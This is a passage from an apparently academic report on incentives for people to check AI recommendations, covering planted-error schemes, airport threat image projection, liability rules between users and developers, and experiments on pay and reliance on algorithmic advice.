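Yin and colleagues instead propose that the principal deliberately show the person a wrong AI output on a small, random share of tasks, and pay a bonus if the person corrects it. Since the person doesn't know which tasks these are, every task offers the same chance of a bonus, however good the AI is.

Write s for the share of tasks with a planted error and b for the bonus. Suppose that effort e catches a share e of errors and costs e²/2. The person then chooses e to maximize

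s·b·e − e²/2,

which gives e = s·b. The AI's error rate does not appear in the formula.

If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus for catching one is 16, in the same units as the cost of effort, the person exerts effort of 0.8 and catches 80% of the planted errors. The bonuses then cost 0.05 × 0.8 × 16, or 0.64 per task, of which half covers the effort and half is rent. To induce the same effort by paying for each correct answer, a principal would have to offer 80 per answer when the AI's error rate is 1%, and would pay almost that much per task on average. At an error rate of 0.1%, the payment would rise to about 800 per task, while the bonuses for planted errors would still cost 0.64.

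With planted errors, the bank also doesn't have to wait for results, because it knows the right answer before the officer opens the file.

This model also leaves out blind overrides, so someone who misses an error accepts the AI's output. That is reasonable if the task is to label an image or enter an amount, because correcting the AI requires knowing the right answer. But a clerk who can only pay or refuse invoices could collect every bonus by refusing them all, so the firm would again need a small fine for wrong refusals.

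Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations that estimated a statistic to a given precision. One used a Pew Research Center survey about messages from the candidates after the 2020 American election, and another used data on protein structure. Planted errors cut the budget needed by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the proteins, compared with methods without them. In another test on the survey data, the simulated workers valued money at only 25% to 75% of what the principal had assumed, and the scheme still produced more precise estimates for the same budget.

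None of these tests used human subjects. The simulated workers chose their effort by the model's own formula, apart from that adjustment, so the savings depend on real people responding to a 5% chance of a bonus roughly as the formula predicts.

### Planting errors in practice

People who can recognise a planted error can save their effort for it. Yin and colleagues recommend planting real AI mistakes that people corrected in the past, since these look like any other mistake. The scheme weakens gradually if people can partly tell the difference. In the example above, if workers think an ordinary task has a 4% chance of containing a planted error instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can identify every planted error, they will stop checking ordinary tasks, but their scores on the planted ones will still look excellent.

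Airports have used planted test items for decades. Software inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of real baggage, a practice called threat image projection, which many countries require by law. Screeners have no AI recommendation to check, but they face a similar difficulty because they are looking for something that is almost never there.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from a European airport. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic because of either a visible flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of trays of loose items and 8% for images of bags.

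These flaws seem to affect screeners' scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats that appeared to pass through other objects were no easier to find, but threats at an odd angle to their surroundings were. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

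The airport research supports planting as a way to measure performance, but it provides little evidence about planting as an incentive. Real bombs are so rare that it is hard to tell whether screeners who see planted images catch more of them. Airports also rely on other benefits of planting. People are more likely to miss a target that seldom appears, and planted images make threats more common and give screeners regular feedback. Screeners also don't earn a bonus for each planted image they find. Under European Union rules, those who score below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

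Airports have a safe way to plant errors. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe the messages that screeners see straight after each decision. These tell screeners whether they found or missed a planted threat. If an alarm did not involve a planted image, the message says so, and the screener knows to treat the alarm as real.

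Planting errors could do more harm than it prevents unless the principal can withdraw each missed plant before anyone acts on it. If the principal plants errors in 5% of cases and people catch 80% of them, 1% of all cases will contain an uncaught planted error. With an AI error rate of 1%, that is about five times the number of real errors that get through. A firm can hold its payments overnight, and a hospital could mix old scans with known diagnoses into a radiologist's queue. Showing a false drug dose to a doctor in an emergency would be much harder to justify. A court or regulator that sees only finished work cannot plant errors.

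Planted errors also change what people learn about the AI. At the same rates, about 84% of the wrong recommendations a person sees would be planted. Someone who judges the AI by experience would think it much less accurate than it is, and might start overriding good advice.

Finally, planted errors cost money to make. If each one costs the firm $20, planting errors in 5% of invoices adds an average of $1 per invoice. Since effort depends only on the product of s and b, the firm could cut this cost by planting a fifth as many errors and paying a bonus five times as large. But larger, rarer bonuses are riskier for the clerk, just as rare audits with large fines are.

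### Bonuses for correct overrides when errors are rare

The two impossibility theorems also don't apply to the bonus for correct overrides from the previous section. They assume that pay depends only on whether the final decision was right, but this bonus also depends on what the AI recommended.

| Pay rule | Payment | AI error rate 5% | AI error rate 1% | AI error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
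| Bonus for any good result | Size of bonus | $125 | $625 | $6,250 |
| | Average pay per invoice | $123.75 | $623.75 | $6,248.75 |
| Bonus for correct overrides, small fine for wrong ones | Size of bonus | $125 | $625 | $6,250 |
| | Average pay per invoice | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Bonus for catching planted errors (5% of invoices), small fine for wrong overrides | Size of bonus | $125 | $125 | $125 |
| | Average pay per invoice, not counting the cost of planting | $5 | $5 | $5 |

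If the firm replaces the small fine with a separate bonus for correctly following the AI, the clerk's rent is $6.25 at every error rate in the table, so the firm's average cost is still only $11.25.

The weakness of this approach is that each bonus must be large when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, the clerk would check 1,250 invoices, on average, for each payment of $6,250. A clerk who dislikes risk would need a larger bonus. If the clerk from the audit example has a standard form of risk aversion, in which wealth doesn't affect attitudes to risk, the bonus must be $129 at an error rate of 5% and $748 at 1%. Below about 0.3%, no bonus is large enough, because the extra satisfaction from a larger bonus shrinks too fast to make up for the smaller chance of earning it. With planted errors in 5% of invoices, a bonus of $129 would be enough however accurate the AI became.

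A very large bonus also tempts people to create the errors they are supposed to find. A clerk who could earn $6,250 by correcting the AI might smudge an invoice before scanning it. Planted errors reduce this temptation because the firm pays only for catching errors it planted.

### When AI makes careless work easier

So far, a check has cost $5 however good the AI is. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model a job in which AI reduces the effort of careless work more than that of careful work. Careful work always succeeds, while careless work sometimes fails. The firm sees only whether the work succeeds, and it cannot impose fines. To get careful work, it must pay a wage for success that is at least the extra effort cost of careful work divided by the chance that careless work fails.

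An invented example shows how this can hurt everyone. Suppose success is worth 100 to the firm, careful work always succeeds, and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. Before AI, careful work costs the worker 10 in effort and careless work costs 6. Care therefore takes 4 more in effort and raises the chance of success by 0.2, so the firm has to pay 4/0.2, or 20, for success to induce it. The firm earns 80, and the worker is left with 10 after effort.

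AI then cuts the effort of careful work to 9 and that of careless work to 2. The firm would have to pay 35 to keep the work careful, leaving it with 65. It does better by accepting careless work, which brings in 80 on average and costs 2 in pay. The firm's profit falls from 80 to 78 and the worker's gain falls from 10 to nothing, even though AI made both kinds of work easier.

A firm might want to ban the AI in that situation, but Fahn and colleagues show that workers who can adopt it on their own will do so, even when this eventually leaves both them and the firm worse off. Better outside job offers can prevent the decline, for the same reason that the clerk's other job options can partly replace a fine.

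How often this happens depends on whether AI saves more effort on careless work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues assume it does, based on studies in which AI helped weaker workers most in jobs like writing and customer support. Those studies measured output and speed, so they are only indirect evidence about the effort that careful checking requires. The assumption still seems plausible for AI recommendations, since signing one without reading it takes almost no effort.

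### Sudden changes in how people work

A gradual improvement in AI can abruptly change a worker's behaviour. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. A worker's expected gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so it is best to delegate either every task or none, and a small change can switch the best choice from one to the other.

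In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, a worker gains 8 for success and loses 6 for failure, and manual work turns out right 75% of the time. One worker finds manual work fairly easy, with effort equivalent to a loss of 1.2 per task, but is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. This person works by hand if the AI is right 66% of the time, but delegates everything without checking if it is right 67% of the time. One extra percentage point of AI accuracy therefore lowers the accuracy of their work from 75% to 67%. A worker who is good at spotting errors would delegate, check, and get about 82% right with the same AI.

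Raising the payment for success from 8 to 10 makes the weaker checker return to manual work. But Huang and colleagues find that stronger incentives can either raise or lower what they call worker quality, which is the value of the results to the institution minus part of the worker's effort. They subtract effort because an institution must compensate people for harder work.

In this model, a larger payment for success never makes an unbiased worker less accurate. It lowers quality only when it leads the worker to put in more effort than the extra accuracy is worth to the institution. This is unlikely with the illustrative figures, because the worker has 14 at stake on each task and quality does not start to fall until the stake is about 87. It is more likely where penalties are severe and errors are minor, such as when a clerk could lose their job over a $50 invoice.

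### AI advice, information gathering and skill

AI advice can also reduce checking when pay is not the problem. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study someone who gets the full benefit of a good decision, knows how accurate the AI is, and can pay for more information after seeing its advice. They prove that when a question has only two possible answers, the advice never makes decisions worse on average, even if the person investigates less. An invoice is either valid or not, so the advice would not worsen the average decision of a clerk who bore the full cost of mistakes and knew the AI's accuracy.

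Good advice can do harm when there are three or more possibilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10% who are severely ill, 1 for the 30% who are mildly ill, and −3 for the other 60%. Without AI, the doctor runs tests and ends up treating most of the severe cases and almost half of the mild ones, for an average benefit of about 0.36 per patient.

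Now suppose the doctor has an AI that identifies every severe case perfectly but gives no information about the other patients. The doctor treats all the severe cases. Testing the remaining patients is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor treats none of them, including the mildly ill who would have benefited. The average benefit falls to 0.30. The doctor is still better off because of the effort saved, but the patients are worse off, and a hospital that wanted the tests done would have to reward the doctor separately for testing.

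Mistaken beliefs about the AI can reduce or reverse the gains from improving it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide their time among projects. If they judge the AI correctly, a better AI always improves the total result, because they spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI lowers the total. If they underrate it, they still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

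Qi and Wang find that correcting workers who overrate the AI is especially valuable to the firm. Correcting those who underrate it can reduce profits, because their excessive caution may make up for a lack of incentive to be careful. A firm that plants errors might therefore gain from letting its staff underrate the AI, as long as they respond by checking more and not by overriding it blindly.

Over a longer period, a reliable AI may also erode the skill that checking requires. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a result by Singh and colleagues in which people learn by dealing with the AI's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. To keep their skill constant, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves:

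γ/(φp + γ),

where φ is the rate of learning from a failure and γ is the rate of forgetting. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, the share is 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. The share still rises if people also learn something from checking correct outputs, provided they learn less than they do from a failure.

If a firm lets these skills fade, its clerks' catch rate q will fall along with the AI's error rate p, and both declines will widen the gap in pay needed to make the clerks check. Planted errors could slow the loss of skill by giving people more failures to practise on. If people learned as much from planted errors as from real ones, putting them in 5% of cases would cut the 91% to about 63%.

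## Theory: dividing liability between the user and the developer

The user of an AI system, such as a clerk or loan officer, can only catch its errors, but the developer can prevent them by spending more on data and testing. A court that awards damages for an error has to decide which of the two pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accidents: where several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will do too little about it. But damages normally equal the harm, so raising the user's share to encourage checking lowers the developer's share and weakens its incentive to reduce the error rate p.

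### A model of checking and investment

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, put both choices into one model, which runs as follows:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price. Buyers know how accurate the technology is in general, but can't see what this developer has spent on improving it.
2. An expert buys the AI or does without it. The AI recommends either a safe action or a risky one. Sometimes it hallucinates, and its recommendation is then right only by luck, half the time.
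3. The expert can pay c to check. The check exposes a hallucination with probability q and never casts doubt on a sound recommendation.
4. The expert acts. The risky action brings a gain but may harm a third party. Whoever is liable then pays for the harm, and the expert also suffers a loss of reputation that nobody else can take over.

Suppose a structural engineer can build to a proven design or to a new one that saves $4,000. The new design would fail on 30% of sites. Each failure would do $20,000 of harm to the building's users and cost the engineer $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. These values come from an illustration in the paper, with the dollar amounts multiplied by 1,000. In this report's notation, c is $200, q is 80%, and p is half the hallucination rate. Courts always trace the harm (θ = 1), and the liable party can always pay, so there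 is no cap L.

### When the engineer checks

Suppose the AI hallucinates on 20% of jobs, so that p is 10%. In 1,000 jobs it recommends the new design 660 times, and 30 of those recommendations are wrong. An engineer who checks all 660 finds 80 hallucinations and uses the proven design in each of those cases. This prevents 24 of the 30 failures but also rejects 56 new designs that would have been fine, because those hallucinated recommendations happened to be right.

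If the engineer is liable, each failure costs them $24,000. Checking avoids $576,000 in failure costs, but it gives up $320,000 of savings on the 80 designs and takes $132,000 worth of effort. The engineer therefore checks, because doing so leaves them $124,000 better off. If the developer is liable, each failure costs the engineer only $4,000 in reputation. Checking would then save the engineer $96,000, much less than it costs, so they don't check.

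The same comparison works at any error rate. Let D be what the engineer loses if the design fails, B the share of sites where it would fail, V the saving from using it, and G the share of jobs on which the AI recommends it. Checking beats following the recommendation unread if

pq(BD − V) ≥ cG.

This is the incentive condition from the invoice example, adjusted for the savings that can be lost if a check leads the engineer to reject the new design. With D at $4,000, the term in brackets is negative. The engineer would want to use the new design even after learning that the AI had hallucinated, so they gain nothing from a check, even a free one, whatever the error rate.

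A liable engineer makes the efficient choice because every cost and benefit in the model falls on them. They check only when the AI's error rate is between about 5% and 43%. Below that range, a check prevents too few failures to be worth its $200 cost. Above it, even a recommendation that has passed a check isn't worth following, so the engineer stays with the proven design.

At an error rate of 10%, the engineer checks only if a failure would cost them a total of about $18,800 or more. An engineer with $20,000 of reputation at stake would therefore check even if the developer paid all the damages. An engineer who was liable for all the damages but could pay only $10,000 would have a total stake of $14,000 and wouldn't check. The developer would owe nothing, so it would have no reason to improve the system either. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay in full, but they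 cite earlier work by Hay and Spier in which it can be best to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot.

### Why the better rule changes as AI improves

If the engineer is liable, the developer in this model spends nothing on accuracy. Buyers can't see this spending, so the developer can't charge more for it, and the developer has no damages to reduce. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to reduce the damages it expects to pay.

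The table compares the two rules when p starts at 10%, using the cost of improving accuracy from De Chiara and colleagues' illustration.

| | Engineer liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| Does the engineer check? | Yes | No |
| AI error rate after investment | 10% | 5.4% |
| Failures per 1,000 jobs | 6 | 16 |
| Sound new designs built per 1,000 jobs | 574 | 662 |
| Average gain per job, after harm and all costs | $2,044 | $2,189 |

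Developer liability does better here even though nobody checks. It leads to 10 more failures but also to 88 more sound designs, and it saves the effort of checking. Someone who gives injuries more weight than their dollar value could reasonably prefer the other rule.

With these figures, user liability is better until the starting error rate falls to about 17%, because the engineer's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements. Developer liability is then better, even though checking remains worthwhile until the error rate reaches about 5%. The fact that users' checks still catch errors is therefore not enough reason to make users liable. De Chiara and colleagues prove that developer liability is always better once the technology is accurate enough. It is also better at every error rate when the risky action is safe enough to take without advice, which in the example means a design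 that fails on less than a sixth of sites. In that case, the engineer would not check a recommendation to use the design before following it, whoever was liable.

Developer liability can also keep an AI off the market. A developer that expects engineers to follow its system without checking, and expects to pay for the failures, may set a price that nobody will accept. In the example, this happens at starting error rates between about 38% and 43%, although a liable engineer would buy the AI and check it at those rates. Few people would want to use such a poor system anyway. De Chiara and colleagues argue that use may also fall because an expert with a reputation to protect may avoid the AI, knowing that they won't check it once the developer is liable. This argument doesn't seem to hold in their own model, because the expert could make the same checks as under user liability and would lose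 less whenever something went wrong, so they should be at least as willing to use the AI.

De Chiara and colleagues show that improving people's ability to check can also lead a liable developer to choose an inefficiently low level of accuracy, because preventing errors then saves the developer less in damages. If users catch 80% of errors, the saving is only a fifth of what it would be if they caught none.

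All of this depends on buyers being unable to see the developer's investment. If they could see it, user liability would make both checking and investment efficient, because engineers would pay more for a system that exposed them to fewer damages. Real buyers can judge the investment partly from published tests and experience, so a developer whose customers are liable probably has some incentive to invest, but not enough to make its investment efficient.

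### Escaping liability by proving a check

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the user liable unless they checked, in which case the developer pays. This seems to combine the advantages of user and developer liability, since the user has a strong reason to check and the developer still pays for the errors that checks miss.

How well dividing liability works depends on what a court can observe. If the court can establish both that the engineer checked and what the check revealed, an engineer who ignores a warning stays liable, so engineers check and act on the result. They check somewhat too much. They keep checking until the AI's error rate falls to 3.6%, although it would be efficient to stop at 5.3%.

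Now suppose the court can establish only that a check took place. The engineer will check at every error rate above 2.3%, but only to pass the liability to the developer. The effort is wasted because the engineer will use the new design whatever the check shows. A large enough reputational loss would prevent this, because the engineer would want to avoid a failure even if the developer paid for it.

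The rule fails when the AI is very accurate, even with full information. Once errors are too rare to make checking worthwhile, the engineer stops checking and becomes liable again, so the developer has no reason to invest. Plain developer liability is better in this case.

Software can record that an engineer opened the AI's sources, but establishing what the engineer noticed in them is much harder. The hiring managers whom Britain's data protection regulator studied had clicked on every application, but clicks alone don't show what the managers noticed.

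### Users who overrate the AI

The engineer knows the AI's true error rate, but the user in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) believes that the AI is more accurate than it is. This user tries to find out whether the risky action would do any good in the case at hand, not whether the AI is right. For example, a doctor whose AI predicts that a treatment is safe might study whether this patient would benefit from it. This effort reduces harm by ruling out pointless treatments, and it has no catch rate q.

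Let p̃ be the error rate that the doctor believes in, v the chance that the treatment brings a gain w, H the harm if the AI is wrong, and α the share of that harm that the doctor pays. The doctor makes the effort if

c ≤ p̃(1 − v)(αH − vw).

If the developer pays everything, α is zero and the right-hand side is negative, so the doctor never makes the effort.

Suppose the treatment brings a gain of $2,000 in half of cases, the harm is $21,000, and the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the doctor thinks it is wrong 5% of the time. Checking the AI's recommendation is worthwhile if it costs less than $1,000, but a fully liable doctor will check only if it costs less than $500.

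If users always believe that the error rate is half its true value, they will pay only half of what an improvement is worth. Full user liability therefore gives the developer only half the proper incentive to improve the system. It also lets the developer charge users more than the system is worth to them.

Obidzinski and Oytana would make the developer pay for as much of the harm as possible without ending the doctor's effort. If the effort costs $300, the doctor must pay for at least 62% of the harm. Leaving the other 38% to the developer raises its incentive to improve from 50% to about 68% of the proper level. If the effort costs too much to be worth inducing, the developer should pay for all the harm. If users have no mistaken beliefs, full user liability is best.

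A negligence rule for the developer can do better than any split. The court sets a minimum quality. A developer that falls short pays for all the harm, and one that meets the standard pays nothing, which leaves the user fully liable. The developer therefore meets the standard to avoid liability, and the user has the strongest possible reason to make an effort. Obidzinski and Oytana find that this generally achieves the best outcome. However, the rule doesn't correct the doctor's mistaken belief. In the example, an effort costing $600 would be worth making, but the doctor will skip it even when fully liable. The doctor would make the effort only with a more accurate belief or a penalty larger than the harm.

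Obidzinski and Oytana point out three practical difficulties with the negligence rule:

- The authorities have to know what quality is worth paying for. If they set the standard too low, the developer builds a poor system that users fail to recognise as poor. If they set it too high, the developer may ignore it and accept liability, and users then stop making an effort.
- Developers may misjudge what a vaguely worded standard requires, especially when the technology is changing fast.
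- A court has to work out whether a wrong prediction came from careless development, bad data or misuse. This is hard when even the system's creators can't fully explain its output.

Strict developer liability avoids some of these questions. The European Union has chosen a form of it for defective AI products, in a directive that member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

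### Splits set by an employer

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online clinic, rather than a court, deciding what share of the loss from a wrong diagnosis its doctors must bear. A doctor can quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, which is wrong 10% of the time, or make an independent one, which is wrong 5% of the time. The independent diagnosis takes 60 units more effort, and a wrong diagnosis causes a loss of 2,000.

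In this report's notation, c is 60, p is 10%, and an independent diagnosis avoids half the errors, so q is effectively 50%. The incentive condition requires D to be at least 60/0.05, or 1,200. The doctors will therefore work independently only if they bear at least 60% of the loss.

The clinic assigns its doctors 40% of the liability, and they confirm the AI's diagnoses. The clinic stays below 60% for two reasons. Shifting liability to doctors gets more expensive as their share rises, partly because doctors become harder to keep. Independent diagnoses also take ten minutes instead of five, so a clinic with 50 patients an hour would need at least nine doctors instead of five. Xiao finds that the gap between the clinic's choice and the best choice for society grows with the harm an error causes.

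Developers can also take on liability voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output may be an example. Agreeing to pay for infringements gives the company a reason to prevent them, so customers can count on it to invest in prevention even though they can't see that investment.

### When the split makes no difference

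In some models, it doesn't matter how liability is divided between the user and the developer. *Market for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Compensation for Medical Errors* (Chopard and Musy, 2022) models two developers who sell diagnostic systems of different quality to doctors. A doctor either relies on their own judgement or buys a system and follows it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient receives fixed damages, and the law divides the cost between the doctor and the developer.

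Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and each error leads to $10,000 in damages, so expected damages are $500 per patient. If the law moves all of this liability from doctors to developers, the price of the system rises by $500. Doctors pay the same in total, developers earn the same, and the quality of their systems doesn't change. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) contains a similar result for companies that build products on another firm's AI model, where making the model's provider liable raises the provider's fees but doesn't change investment or anyone's profits.

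In Chopard and Musy's model, higher damages make doctors more concerned about accuracy, so the developer of the cheaper system makes it more accurate. The better system is already as accurate as it can be. A cap on damages would therefore reduce the quality of the cheaper system, regardless of how the law divided liability.

These results look incompatible with De Chiara and colleagues', but the models make different assumptions about what users know and what they can do.

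| Model | What users know about p | What effort users can make | Effect of moving liability from the user to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Chiara and colleagues | Only the general level of the technology | Checking for hallucinations | More accuracy, usually less checking |
| Obidzinski and Oytana | They underestimate it | Studying whether the action is worthwhile | More accuracy, but effort ends if the user's share is too small |
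| Chopard and Musy | The exact value | None | A higher price and the same accuracy |

When users in Obidzinski and Oytana's model have no mistaken beliefs, the developer chooses the right accuracy whoever is liable, because the price reflects accuracy. The same is true in Chopard and Musy's market. But in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a user who pays for too little of the harm still stops making an effort. Chopard and Musy's model leaves this problem out because its doctors have no effort to make. How liability is divided is therefore irrelevant only when buyers know the error rate and checking doesn't matter. Neither condition is likely to hold where the law relies on a person to catch the AI's mistakes.

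### Liability and the decision to use AI

Liability also affects whether people consult an AI at all. In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh model a doctor choosing between a standard treatment and a nonstandard one, such as a much higher dose of a cancer drug. In their model, the law protects a doctor who gives the standard treatment, even if it turns out to be wrong for the patient. Some lawyers and doctors expect AI advice to become the new standard as it improves. The table shows when a doctor would be liable for harm under each standard.

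| AI recommends | Doctor gives | Liable if medical custom sets the standard | Liable if the AI sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes, with a higher risk of being sued | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes, with a lower risk of being sued | No |

Dai and Singh find that doctors may use AI in easy cases and avoid it in harder ones, where they are less sure of the right treatment. An invented example under the first approach shows why. The right treatment is worth 100 to the patient, and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Consulting it earns the doctor a fee of 2 and costs the patient 1. The nonstandard treatment earns the doctor an extra 60. If that treatment is wrong, the doctor's expected liability is 40 without AI, 60 if the AI advised against it and 20 if the AI advised it. The doctor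 values the patient's gains as much as their own.

| How sure the doctor is that the nonstandard treatment is right | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| 95% | Consults the AI and ignores its advice |
| 75% | Gives the nonstandard treatment without consulting the AI |
| 65% | Consults the AI and follows its advice |

At 95%, the doctor consults the AI to earn the fee, since there is little risk of ending up in court after ignoring correct advice. At 75%, that risk outweighs the fee. Following the AI instead would raise the patient's chance of getting the right treatment from 75% to 80%, but would often mean giving the less profitable one. So the doctor avoids the AI even though it would have helped the patient. At 65%, the AI's information is valuable enough to outweigh the lost revenue.

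Pay and liability act together in this case, but liability alone can have a similar effect. If the nonstandard treatment pays little extra, a doctor may give the standard treatment, which protects against liability, without consulting an AI that might have recommended the nonstandard one.

A more accurate AI can make doctors consult it less. If the error rate in the example fell to 10%, the doctor would stop consulting the AI about patients for whom they were roughly 92% to 94% sure, because ignoring it would now be more dangerous. The doctor was already ignoring the advice about these patients, so the patients lose nothing, and a fall in AI use is not always a bad sign.

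If the AI's advice were the legal standard, doctors would no longer give the standard treatment just to stay protected, but they might consult the AI about patients who didn't need it, to avoid liability. A heavy penalty for departing from its advice could also make doctors more likely to avoid the AI. Dai and Singh find that neither approach is better for all patients. They also find that insurers can reduce unnecessary consultations by paying the fee only when the doctor follows the AI. But where the doctor is supposed to check the AI, that payment would reward agreeing with it whether or not it is right.

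Dai and Singh take the AI's accuracy as fixed. In *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) add a developer that can improve it. They study an American anti-discrimination rule that can make healthcare providers liable for relying on an algorithm that works less well for a disadvantaged group. In their model, the doctor pays if they follow such an algorithm's wrong advice about a patient from that group.

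Suppose the right treatment is worth 100, using the AI costs 10 after the doctor's fee, and the AI is wrong about 20% of disadvantaged patients. Without liability, the doctor uses it for 40% of them. An expected liability of 50 for each wrong treatment cuts this to 20%, so the rule reduces access for the people it was meant to protect. But the developer earns a fee each time a doctor uses its system, so the drop in use gives it a reason to improve the system. If it lowered the error rate to 10%, use would rise to 50%. Luan and colleagues find that as liability increases from a low level, use first falls and then recovers. When liability is high enough, the developer makes the system equally accurate for both groups. Requiring equal accuracy instead can leave both groups worse off, because the developer may comply mainly by letting the system get worse for the advantaged group.

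User liability influences this developer, unlike the one in De Chiara and colleagues' model, because doctors know how accurate the system is for each group and use it less when its accuracy is poor. But the doctors in Luan and colleagues' model don't choose how carefully to check its recommendations. Another version of the paper, *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), acknowledges that relying more on AI may lead doctors to examine patients less carefully.

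### Explanations and the doctor's liability

An AI's design can affect both how often it makes errors and who pays for them. In Luan and colleagues' model, for example, the doctor is not liable if the developer makes the system equally accurate for both groups. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations can shift liability too. They compare an opaque "Oracle" with an "AI Colleague" that explains its conclusions as well as another doctor could.

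A doctor who agrees with a wrong Oracle has a good defence, because they could not have seen the mistake. They might share the damages with the manufacturer or pay nothing. A doctor who overrides a correct Oracle pays all the damages. The earlier rule for lopsided penalties applies, with F as the doctor's loss in the first case and G as the loss in the second. If the doctor would pay a quarter of the damages after agreeing with a wrong Oracle, agreeing is safer for the doctor unless the AI is wrong more than 80% of the time. Wei and colleagues consider this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves at the patient's expense.

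With an AI Colleague, the doctor pays in full for agreeing with a wrong recommendation, because the explanation should have revealed the mistake. The doctor also pays in full for rejecting a correct one. Wei and colleagues compare always agreeing with assessing each recommendation. They assume that the catch rate q rises and false alarms become less frequent as the doctor's diligence, the AI's accuracy and the quality of its explanations increase.

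Suppose the AI is wrong 30% of the time, its explanations are perfect, and the doctor is 80% as diligent as a perfect one. Under Wei and colleagues' formulas, the doctor catches 56% of errors and wrongly rejects 6% of correct recommendations. With damages of $10,000, always agreeing costs the doctor an average of $3,000 per case, while assessing each recommendation costs $1,740. Assessing costs less than always agreeing if the doctor is at least 50% as diligent as a perfect one. If the explanations were half as good, that threshold would be 81%.

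The model leaves out the cost of effort, so it treats diligence as a trait of doctors rather than a choice. If assessing recommendations had a cost c, the doctor in the example would assess them only if c were below $1,260. The assumption that explanations help doctors catch errors is also optimistic. Obidzinski and Oytana note that explanations have not been very successful at reducing overreliance. If explanations don't help doctors find mistakes, an AI Colleague would expose them to more liability without making them any better at avoiding it.

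Wei and colleagues argue that once a system is accurate enough to be certified, its manufacturer should care more about explaining its output than about making the system more accurate, because explanations shift responsibility to the doctor. They see this as an advantage, since it gives doctors a reason to think for themselves. But it also recreates the conflict between checking and investment, because a manufacturer that can avoid damages by adding explanations has less reason to lower p.

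## Controlled experiments on pay, penalties and reliance on AI

Economic models predict that people will check AI advice more when they have more to gain from being right or more to lose from being wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by randomly assigning people to different pay schemes and comparing how they use the same AI advice. Most of these experiments use bonuses. Few directly test a fine for accepting a wrong AI answer, and the closest one combines the fine with a reward for right answers.

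### Bonuses for accuracy

Paying people to be accurate does not necessarily make them check. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices and gave about two-thirds of them advice from an algorithm. Some earned a fixed amount, some earned more for performing well, and some competed in a tournament. Performance pay and the tournament both made people spend longer on the task, and made those with the algorithm's advice rely on it more. This was reasonable because the algorithm was usually closer to the true price than they were, but their final estimates did not become clearly more accurate. Experiments from 1986 and 1990 had found that incentives made people use algorithms less. According to Greiner and colleagues, the incentives in those experiments seemed to encourage unproductive effort.

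A bonus for accuracy should also lead people to reject wrong advice, if they can recognise it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this effect with mazes, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) did not find it with fact-checking. In that study, online raters, some with help from an AI assistant, judged whether AI-generated sentences were accurate. The main results cover sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right 60% of the time. Raters in the bonus groups could earn an extra hour's pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

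Raters without the assistant were right 67.3% of the time on ordinary pay and 68.9% with the bonus, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus did seem to help them on the sentences the assistant got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the assistant's verdict and reasoning did significantly worse on those sentences than raters without the assistant, and the bonus did not change that, even though it led raters to spend more time, as the models predict. The increase in time was about the same whatever help they had.

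Changing what the assistant showed raters affected their accuracy more than the bonus did. Raters who saw the assistant's search results and quoted evidence, but no verdict, were right 73.3% of the time with ordinary pay and 72.4% with the bonus. Their advantage over unaided raters disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice. The groups were small, averaging about 72 raters, and the assisted bonus groups worked a week later than the others, so the study could have missed a modest effect of pay.

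The difference between the tasks may explain why a bonus worked for mazes but not for fact-checking. Anyone who traces a route carefully can see whether it leads out of the maze, but a fact-checker can read a misleading explanation carefully and still believe it.

### Bonuses for working without the AI

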